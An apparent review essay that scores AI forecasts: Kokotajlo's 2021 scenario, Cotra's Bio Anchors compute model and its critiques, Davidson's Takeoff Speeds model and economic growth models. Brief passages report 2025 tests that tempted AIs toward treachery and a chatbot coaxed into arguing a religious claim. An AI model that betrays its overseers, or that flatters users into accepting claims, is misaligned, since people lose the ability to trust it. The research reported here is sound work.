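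Reviewers disagree even about which predictions came true. Spicer listed "We don't see anything substantially bigger" among the most impressive calls for 2024, but Collier told Kokotajlo that it hadn't happened. She said that companies did shift towards efficiency but that some also trained bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed.

### Kokotajlo's own review

Kokotajlo told Collier, who called his predictions "frighteningly accurate", that reality had come closer to the story than even he had expected. He mainly claims credit for the sequence in which models that predict text become models that generate it, then models that reason in writing before they answer, and finally agents. He says he predicted all of these transitions and roughly when they would happen.

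He added that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years", but some of the years weren't exact. The story was right about the method of letting a model write notes to itself, but probably a little late. In the story, the method is still a disappointment in 2024, and running models for longer becomes fashionable in 2025. Spicer was already using OpenAI's reasoning models as graders at the start of 2025, and the version of o3-mini he used is dated 31 January.

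Collier thought the money claims for 2023 had come true, citing training runs that cost over $100 million and OpenAI's annualized revenue of more than $2 billion by the end of the year. At that rate a company takes in $100 million in under three weeks, so the claim about recouping training costs easily holds. The claim about the costs themselves is less certain, because Kokotajlo had written "hundreds of millions" and Collier's figure was only "over $100 million".

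He conceded he had overestimated how fast manufacturers would build chip factories and how much AI would help design chips, though he thought his claims weren't quantitative enough to say how wrong they were. Collier said that nearly all the new factories ran late and that she didn't think any were producing in 2024. This seems to conflict with Spicer's count of seven, unless she meant factories for the most advanced chips. The shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

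The scenario also put too much emphasis on video games, both as a product and as a way to train models. When a commenter on Spicer's post asked Kokotajlo in early 2025 what he would change about his last two chapters, he named this first. A year later he told Collier that most video games are visual and many run in real time, so a language model has to process an enormous number of images to play one. He said this is very expensive, and a ChatGPT that plays Minecraft with its users wouldn't bring OpenAI much extra revenue. He thought he should have done "more napkin math about the business side".

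His biggest concession was on propaganda. He said that some of what he described did happen, but not on the scale he had feared. He usually explains this by saying that governments, companies and political campaigns have been slower to adopt the technology than he expected, but he told Collier he was no longer sure this was true. He also suspects that he extrapolated a trend that reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the political left and to use their moderation rules to influence debate. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to build their own platforms in response. Instead the companies did less of it, and some ended up supporting Donald Trump.

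Kokotajlo still thinks the techniques he described would work. Someone at OpenAI told him that, in their opinion, the product teams in effect train ChatGPT to keep users and sell them upgrades. This is hearsay, but it is close to the story's idea of training on people's reactions. He also has "huge error bars" on how much propaganda there is. It could be as common as he predicted without anyone noticing, because bot farm operators don't publish their results, or the effect could be negligible.

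This uncertainty applies to only part of the prediction. Hidden propaganda is hard to count, but much of what Kokotajlo expected it to cause would be easy to see, such as most people living inside one of four ideological internets. That hasn't happened. In early 2025 he joked that, with Elon Musk owning Twitter and Trump running Truth Social, things were "maybe" on track even without the Mormons. By 2026 he was telling Collier that the prediction had failed, because plenty of people on the left still use Twitter and the split between it and its rival Bluesky never went far enough.

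### The claims for 2025 and 2026

Spicer stopped at 2024, so most of the evidence for the last two chapters is what Kokotajlo and Collier said in their interview. This evidence is weaker because Kokotajlo was judging his own work and much of 2026 was still to come. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also gives an estimate for training runs, but it comes from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, so it isn't independent of him either. The project's best guess is that no leading company has trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it describes its uncertainty as extremely wide because companies reveal so little.

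| Year | Claim | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | Partly right; it came in 2022, with a caveat | Astral Codex Ten; Collier |
| 2025 | Training language models on games produces agents | Wrong | Collier |
| 2025 | Developers run models for longer before they answer | Right | Collier |
| 2025 | Making models bigger has gone out of fashion | Probably right | AI Futures Project |
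| 2025 | Researchers tempt AIs into treachery and argue over the results | Right | Collier |
| 2025 | People can get an AI to argue almost anything, even that Islam is true | Right, on one informal test | Collier |
| 2025 | A popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | Apparently wrong | Collier |
| 2026 | AI assistants work for serious economic tasks | Right | Collier |
| 2026 | AI companions play video games with their users | Wrong | Collier |
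| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Right, and probably too low | Collier |
| 2026 | A new chip shortage follows a period of relief | Partly right; the relief never came | Collier |
| 2026 | AI has not accelerated world GDP growth | Open, probably right | Collier |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk about their feelings instead of denying them | Partly right | Collier |
| 2026 | Chatbots from rival political blocs hold different views | Mostly wrong | Collier |
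| 2026 | AI propaganda has become much more powerful | Probably wrong | Collier; Astral Codex Ten |
| 2026 | The internet has split into four ideological territories | Wrong | Collier |

Excluding the open claim about GDP, these verdicts average 1.0 on Spicer's correctness scale, a little below his 1.13 for 2024. The average depends on how we divide the story into claims. The three failures on rival chatbots, propaganda and the split internet largely come from one mistaken idea, and counting them as a single miss raises the average to 1.15.

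The Diplomacy milestone came three years early, with a system called Cicero, but Kokotajlo thinks it was "kind of cheating". As he remembers it, Cicero matched good human players only when they didn't know they were facing an AI, because its developers had found that players who knew could talk it into giving up its resources. If the milestone requires matching experts who know they are playing an AI, it is unclear whether it was met in 2022.

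Kokotajlo says he was "totally wrong" about how agents would arrive. Companies combined language models with reinforcement learning, as he expected, but they trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research rather than games.

He was more generous to himself about the date. He told Collier he had predicted that good agents that use a computer, browse the internet and run for long periods would start to appear in 2025. The 2025 chapter is less specific than he remembered. It describes a system that plays Diplomacy and can learn other tasks "in a sort of agentic way". Browsing the web for a user comes up in the 2022 chapter, as something people dream about, and assistants only become useful for serious work in 2026. Both he and Collier consider the 2026 claim one of the story's best, and it deserves that credit.

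Collier thought the forecast about safety tests had clearly come true. In 2025, researchers contrived many situations where an AI could seemingly gain by treachery, the results were confusing, and people argued about what they meant. Kokotajlo also tried his own control case and, after a lot of coaxing, got ChatGPT to more or less tell him that Islam is true. One conversation isn't much of a test, though the claim is modest. As for the AI-written LessWrong post, neither of them could remember one, and Collier thought they would have.

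Kokotajlo said the number of chatbot users was "already billions". He gave no source, and "regularly" could mean several things, but the forecast was only for hundreds of millions.

He cited GDP as another case where he had underestimated AI, recalling that he had predicted no GDP growth from AI in 2026. He had actually written that AI products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet", which is a safer claim because AI companies can add many billions of dollars to output without visibly changing the growth rate of the world economy. The GDP figures for 2026 won't be complete until some time in 2027.

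The scenario's claim about chips was half right. In the story, manufacturers catch up with demand in 2024, and a new boom overwhelms them in 2026. The shortage never let up, so the 2026 chapter correctly describes a shortage but not how it arose. A grader who treats each chapter as conditional on the one before can't score the 2026 claim, because manufacturers did not catch up in 2024.

Kokotajlo called the passage about chatbots and their feelings partly right and partly wrong. Companies did at first make their chatbots deny having feelings, and the denials didn't last. By 2026 Anthropic was putting a lot of work into the character of its model Claude, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT more as a tool. The story attributes the change to users who find denials boring, but Collier thought that Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had acted out of conviction, and that ChatGPT was too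 dominant among ordinary users for personality to affect a chatbot's sales much.

The political differences between chatbots also turned out smaller than in the story. Collier said that models from all the major developers, including the Chinese ones, give similar answers to many controversial questions. A Chinese developer had told her that the Communist Party's line is a crude outer layer, and that the models underneath reflect much the same training data as everyone else's. She thinks xAI's attempt to give Grok different politics has had limited success. Kokotajlo replied that a company that wanted to influence its users would tilt its model too slightly for outsiders to notice, though he doesn't believe any company is doing this.

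### Technical claims against social ones

While skimming, Spicer got the impression that the specific technical claims were more accurate than the ones about society. The later chapters fit that impression. Of the eight claims in the table that are mainly about what AI can do or how researchers build, test and use it, five are right, one is partly right and two are wrong. Of the eight about users, markets, politics and culture, one is right, two are partly right, four are wrong and one is open.

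Like Kokotajlo, the science-fiction writers Arb scored were right more often on predictions it labelled as purely about technology than on those that were also about its effects on the economy or culture. Based on Karnofsky's counts, excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right on 73% of the purely technological predictions and 32% of the rest, Clarke on 51% and 40%, and Heinlein on 41% and 19%.

One reason may be that the technical claims depend on fewer assumptions. If models that write notes to themselves give better answers, somebody will probably build them. To predict separate partisan internets, Kokotajlo had to be right about the technology, what companies would do with it, how their opponents would react, and whether ordinary users would follow. His worst technical misses have a similar explanation. He told Collier that researchers already knew how to make AI play video games, so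 he was wrong about game-playing companions because he misjudged whether anyone would pay for them.

### Too slow or too fast?

Where Kokotajlo was wrong about AI capabilities, he tended to predict them too late. The Diplomacy milestone came three years early, and written reasoning worked sooner than in his story. Spicer also found the predictions "under-optimistic on capabilities". Kokotajlo underestimated adoption too, since he had chatbot growth levelling off in 2024 and his figure for users in 2026 was probably too low. The American chip controls also came sooner than he predicted.

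Kokotajlo expected new chip factories, AI's contribution to chip design and nearly all the political developments to come sooner than they did. Collier suggested that he misjudged the factories because people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this and now considers it a myth. He pointed out that AI had spread through society faster than he predicted, and that he had correctly written in the 2023 chapter that self-driving cars weren't coming soon.

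As Collier told him, the first point doesn't answer her, because people can start using a chatbot without anyone building anything new where they live. The second is better, since it shows he didn't expect everything physical to happen quickly. But the factories are the only large construction project in the story, and he got them wrong in the direction she described.

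## How did the compute model of 2020 reach a date near 2050, and what did it get wrong?

Bio Anchors estimated that transformative AI would need about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the largest projects used in 2020, and assumed developers would close that gap at roughly 2.5x a year, which takes 30 years. They have been closing it much faster, in large part because algorithms improved more quickly than Cotra expected. But correcting the growth rate alone doesn't bring the date forward to 2030. People who get 2030 from a model like hers also assume that transformative AI needs less compute, and nobody can yet measure how much it needs.

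### How much compute would it take?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain's computation, which she estimated at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation to run, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it. In the main version of her model,

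training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

where F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of data points it has to learn from. She took α to be about 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the amount of data by about 74%. Her median for P was around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly less than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

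H is the **effective horizon length**, the number of seconds of experience that go into one data point. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a year-long project might need a year to get a single data point. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Long horizons might be necessary for abilities such as learning new skills quickly, because evolution shaped those abilities over generations that each lasted years. Short horizons might be enough if researchers can split long tasks into pieces, or if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

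She therefore used three neural-network anchors, with short, medium and long horizons. Even the short-horizon anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, which is about 30 million years of experience at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Three other anchors take a different route:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does by age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by a thousand, because neural networks need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a human reader about 100 lifetimes.
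- The genome anchor assumes that a transformative model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but still has to learn over long horizons.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10²¹ animals, each with the brain of a nematode worm performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, for 10¹⁶ seconds. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Scott Alexander's 2026 post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match her report.)

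Cotra then ruled out compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and gave less probability to everything from there up to 10²⁷. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, or at least made a great deal of money on the way to one.

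| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
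| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

Cotra set the weights by judgment, and wrote that they depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". The most important input to Bio Anchors, the standard example of a formal model, is therefore an informal guess about which of six analogies is right. David Roodman, who built the growth model of the world economy, reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was of the decision to spread weight across different analogies.

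It's hard to test the anchors against the AI of the time. Cotra noted that her framework implied the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and that this was "not obviously inconsistent" with what people saw. But AI models and animals have such different abilities that they are hard to rank against each other. GPT-3, for example, could write passable English but couldn't forage like a bee.

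The report also contains some forecasts that look more like Kokotajlo's. In July 2020, Cotra described how a company might automate customer service calls by training a language model on internet text, fine-tuning it on transcripts of calls, and then improving it by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. OpenAI built ChatGPT in much the same way. She also thought short-horizon models could speed up routine programming and act as personal assistants that book appointments and handle routine shopping. Kokotajlo's scenario, written a year later, includes an assistant that buys a USB stick. None of these predictions affects the model's date, so a scorer who looks only at that date will miss them.

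### How much compute would anyone buy?

The second half of the model forecasts how much compute developers could buy for the largest training run each year. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest run would be $1 billion in 2025, double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP, and then grow with the economy at 3% a year.

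Meanwhile better algorithms would lower the requirement, at the rates in the table and up to the limits in its last column.

To get the probability for a given year, the model works out what share of each anchor's distribution of compute requirements is affordable, multiplies that share by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results. In 2050, one percent of US GDP would be nearly $500 billion and a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the largest run could use around 2 × 10³² FLOP. The medium-horizon requirement has fallen a thousandfold by then, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so more than half of that anchor's distribution is affordable. The three anchors with lower requirements are mostly affordable, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors mostly are not. Those three and the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 65%, but each distribution spans many orders of magnitude and is still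 partly unaffordable, so the total comes to roughly half.

The full calculation gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's post *Biological Anchors* (2022). The probability could never exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, nobody would build transformative AI this century. In August 2022 she moved her own median estimate to about 2040.

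### How the growth rate sets the date

Most of this reduces to a simple formula: the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute. For a gap of twelve, that gives:

| Yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |
| 12x | 11 | 2031 |

Growth of 12x a year sounds almost five times as fast as 2.5x, but it covers orders of magnitude only 2.7 times as fast.

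Constant growth is a simplification that Cotra didn't make. In her model, physical compute grows about 4x a year up to 2025, when her projected budget would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (over a thousand times what GPT-3 used), and only about 1.9x a year after that. Real growth will probably slow too, because much of it has come from rising budgets. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post about the limits on training compute, estimates that physical compute is growing 3.55x a year but would grow only 1.4x a year once budgets stop rising, since only price and performance would still be improving. At those rates, training compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then takes another 22 years to grow by the same factor again.

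Suppose effective compute grows 12x a year until 2028, and after that physical compute grows 1.4x a year while algorithms keep improving 3x a year. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude then closes in 2033, compared with 2031 if growth never slows. If algorithmic progress also slows, to 1.5x a year, the gap closes in 2038 or 2039.

### Alexander's post-mortem

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, February 2026) compared the model's inputs with estimates by Epoch AI. Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and on the price of compute. Their main mistake was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was really about 200%, which means that the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year. They also left out the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller mistake.

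Cotra deserves credit for the spending forecast, because other forecasters guessed far too low. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was about $35 million, but at least one company had spent over $100 million by 2023. Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model underestimated how fast training spending would grow, at about 1.9x a year against a measured 2.5x. Over a decade, that difference compounds to a factor of about 15.

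Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which meant the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. A second study, of six domains, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose slower rates, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. She argued that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

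Her caution explains only part of the error. A halving time of 16 months is an improvement of about 68% a year, still far below 200%. According to Alexander's post-mortem, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks. It is slow where researchers have already found the easy improvements, as with AlexNet, and fast at the frontier. The 200% figure is an estimate from a fairly small number of models tested in different ways, and it includes some gains from better training data.

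Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6x better every year, compared with an actual 10.7x. The 3.6x is probably a mistake. In the same post, it is the measured growth in physical compute, which he multiplies by 3.0 for better algorithms to get roughly 10.7x. John Crox, who wrote the 2025 update of the Takeoff Speeds model that Alexander relied on, puts the model's original growth at about 2.5x a year. This is consistent with the model's settings, in which spending grows 1.9x a year and software a little over 1.2x, for a total of 2.3x or 2.4x before hardware gets any cheaper. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3x and 2.6x, depending on the anchor. Growth of 3.6x a year would have closed the gap in about 2042, a decade before her median.

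Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's. This is partly true in the simple formula. With Cotra's other inputs for the years after 2025, raising algorithmic progress from 1.4x to 3x a year moves the date from 2048 to 2036.

But the simple formula leaves out the ceilings that Cotra's model puts on algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its ceiling, a thousandfold reduction in required compute, in a little over six years. The largest training run would then reach that anchor's median requirement in about 2044, the same year as at her original rate. Faster progress would raise the probabilities for the 2020s and 2030s, since each anchor's distribution is wide. But moving the median by much would also require raising the ceilings, which Alexander doesn't mention.

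Alexander also treats Cotra's horizon as if it were task length. Her horizon is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. Alexander uses METR's results to argue that AI has already passed the "seconds" anchor without becoming transformative, which would rule that anchor out. But a model that has learned mostly from short problems may still be able to finish long ones. If models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do work that takes a person hours, that seems to favour the short-horizon anchor. That anchor also requires about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Even after six years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be equivalent to less than a tenth of that requirement.

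Two earlier critics had noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress was weak. The blogger nostalgebraist, who also wrote the 2021 essay doubting that larger models would become noticeably smarter, argued that Bio Anchors rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. He briefly mentioned the forecast of algorithmic progress as another reason for doubt. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for quantities such as the halving time of algorithms. The wide spread of dates in Bio Anchors comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the compute requirement, though a reader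 could easily believe that it also covered uncertainty about growth.

### The Takeoff Speeds model and its 2025 rerun

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Bio Anchors, estimates how long AI would take to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. His best guess was that this would need 10,000 times more effective compute. His model simulates how quickly effective compute grows. In it, chips and algorithms improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on them, and investment jumps once companies and governments notice how much money AI could make.

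The model took its estimate of the total compute requirement mostly from Bio Anchors. Kokotajlo, who wrote the informal scenario, helped to explain this model, which became the leading formal one of the next few years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the lessons of the report, includes a section explaining the framework, and Davidson credits Kokotajlo with writing most of it.

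In the original Takeoff Speeds model, the economy is fully automated in about 2040. (Alexander gives a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors.) Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which gave growth in effective compute of about 12x a year. He also lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², counted with 2022 algorithms.

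| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Measured growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Mean of Crox's scenarios, some with slowdowns | about 2030 |

Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone only bring the date to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from the lower requirement, which on its own moves the date further than the measured growth does.

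Crox got the lower requirement by working backwards from existing AI. He estimated that the systems of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In the Takeoff Speeds model, going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Starting from 2.5%, it takes a little over five, so the requirement is 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

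Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% is a judgment. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and said the estimate was hard to ground empirically. His evidence included METR's tests, in which the best models of late 2024 did about as well on research engineering problems as human researchers did in four hours. He also drew on interviews with researchers, who disagreed about how soon AI would automate much of their work. The definition is open to argument too, because it counts AI as able to automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year, whether or not any have done so.

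The size of the remaining gap matters even more. If 2024's systems could automate only 1% of research tasks, the requirement rises by less than half an order of magnitude, to about 5 × 10³². But in Crox's conservative scenario, where the gap from 1% to 100% is eight orders of magnitude and growth slows sharply, the requirement is about 10³⁵ and full automation comes around 2035. Davidson had estimated the gap from seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size. The rerun therefore drops most of Cotra's biological anchors but still uses biology to estimate the remaining gap.

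Crox's reasoning has an advantage over Cotra's because, unlike her, he could start from systems that already did some useful research. But he still extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. In his aggressive scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which is less than three months away, and his central dates are still in the future.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in 2021. Alexander paraphrased the argument in *Biological Anchors* as a dialogue in which Cotra points out that the same method would also have given a date around 2050 if applied in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that people keep trying such estimates and that they never work. He predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate showing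 that general AI is 30 years away.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky also argued, more specifically, that researchers would find new paradigms that a forecast of algorithmic progress couldn't capture. If the existing approach wasn't going to work until the 2050s, people would search hard for a better one and probably succeed sooner. Alexander thinks the general argument for shorter timelines was about right, although the existing approach is the one that worked.

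Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered Yudkowsky that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly didn't make, about how developers would build transformative AI and how closely overall timelines should follow the compute estimates. In his essay about bounding timelines, Karnofsky said he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In his summary of the model for general readers, he had conceded that its many assumptions were a reason to trust it less.

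The model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and never reaches 90% this century, so an 80% interval runs from 2031 to some time after 2100, if it ends at all. The upper bound is very weak, while the lower bound is more informative but also more likely to prove wrong. If transformative AI arrives before 2031, the outcome will fall outside even this interval, and Karnofsky's defence won't be enough.

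In 2026, a LessWrong writer replying to Alexander sided with Yudkowsky and compared Bio Anchors to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses together. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the random errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. This only works if the person guessing understands the problem well enough to get each guess within a factor of about two. The writer argued that averaging six anchors hides the ignorance behind them, and that basing the upper anchor on nematode brains should make readers suspicious of the others. Alexander had defended the average by pointing out that the extreme anchors cancel and that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date. The writer answered that two absurd estimates happening to cancel is no reason to trust the estimates between them.

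The same reply argued that Yudkowsky's new paradigm had arrived when developers began to run models for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, although earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the one before. Alexander considers this deviation too small to show up over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter who agreed with him noted that long runs soon become more expensive than hiring people, so developers can't extend them indefinitely. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a paradigm. But if better results now come from compute that models use after training, a forecast of training compute leaves out a growing source of improvement.

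The reply's claim that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right is weaker. Yudkowsky mainly argued that nobody could predict when AI would arrive, and, at least in Alexander's account, he forecast only that it would come sooner than Cotra thought. That forecast is much harder to get wrong than one with percentages, and the arrival date is still unknown.

Kokotajlo's experience with the model is better evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint. Cotra had published it with tools that let readers compare their own forecasts for the inputs, and Kokotajlo went through her spreadsheet changing each value he disagreed with. He remembers getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. He replied that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models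 to what they already believe. So Yudkowsky was wrong that this kind of estimate always gives 30 years, but whether the model gave 10 years or 30 depended on the user's judgment.

Social pressure could have influenced those choices. A commenter under Alexander's post-mortem suggested that the conclusion was more or less fixed beforehand, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into it, because she had relied on almost the only suitable study. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, in which she made about five changes that shortened her timelines. None was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, and she said they came mostly from further thinking and conversations, not from events. This shows that she could have reached an earlier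 date in 2020 without new data, but it doesn't explain why she didn't.

### Could 2050 still be right?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had held bad timelines, and that these had determined their spending. He invited readers to prove him wrong. One commenter answered that nothing has falsified the timelines in Bio Anchors, because Cotra's definition of transformative AI is so demanding. Most economists consider even 6% growth a year implausible this century. The commenter still thought a median around 2050 was reasonable for transformative AI by that definition, and gave 2045 as their own median.

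This is a fair reading of the definition, but it supports the date better than the model. If effective compute grows 12x a year until 2028, then 2.1x a year because budgets have stopped rising and algorithmic progress has halved from 3x to 1.5x, the largest run in 2050 would use around 10³⁹ FLOP, nearly sixteen orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. If transformative AI arrived only then, its requirement would be above the median of the long-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of 15%. Her date would be correct because her underestimates of the growth in compute and the amount required had offset each other.

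## What did the economic models predict, and can they be scored yet?

Compute models estimate when somebody could afford to build transformative AI, while economic models address whether economic growth could ever accelerate to 20% or 30% a year. Most economic models put such growth decades away or gave no date, so the years since 2021 have hardly tested them. David Roodman's model of world output is a partial exception, because the trend line he fitted implies growth of about 9% a year now, and actual growth is about 3%.

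### Roodman's model of world output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. His data start in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. On average, the economy grew faster as it got larger.

Roodman's explanation is that people reinvest part of what they produce, and some of this goes into new ideas, which everyone can use at once, unlike a drill bit. In his worked example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then reinvest four times as much, so in the next generation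 each input grows from 2 to 6 and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world gets. Roodman thought this assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research.

Without its random component, his model comes down to

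growth rate = a × Y^B

where Y is GWP, and a and B are constants estimated from history. If B were zero, growth would be constant. If B is positive, growth speeds up as output rises, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman's trend line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies a B of about 0.56.

Roodman then added random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

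Roodman also knew that this kind of forecast had gone wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which is now five weeks away. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and checking how surprising the next figure was. Growth in the 19th century was surprisingly fast. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low, so the model was already predicting too much growth before anyone used it to forecast the 2020s.

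### Davidson on explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether gross world product (GWP) might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss Cotra's dates. The historical evidence conflicts. Output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years. But GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and if that pattern continued, growth would pass 30% within a few decades.

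Davidson thought one theory could explain both trends. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. After about 1880, people in developed countries responded to rising incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, the economy could turn extra output into more AI instead of more people, and the loop would start again.

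A simplified version of the mathematics has only one input. Let K stand for everything the economy can accumulate by reinvesting, s for the share of output it reinvests, and r for the returns to scale:

output = K^r

growth rate of K = s × K^(r − 1)

Each time K quadruples, the growth rate doubles if r is 1.5 and halves if r is 0.5. Falling birth rates in effect took labour out of K, and the returns to the remaining inputs were too low for growth to keep accelerating. Advanced AI would add something equivalent to labour back into K.

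Some evidence supports the historical half of this theory. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation, and found that their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. The chance of five regions matching by luck is 1 in 120. But Davidson noted that Eurasia also seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, so population might not explain much of the difference in technology.

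Experts on growth were far more sceptical. In the survey Davidson used, every one of them was 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He was cautious about this result because the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and they hadn't been shown the data from before 1900 or asked specifically about explosive growth.

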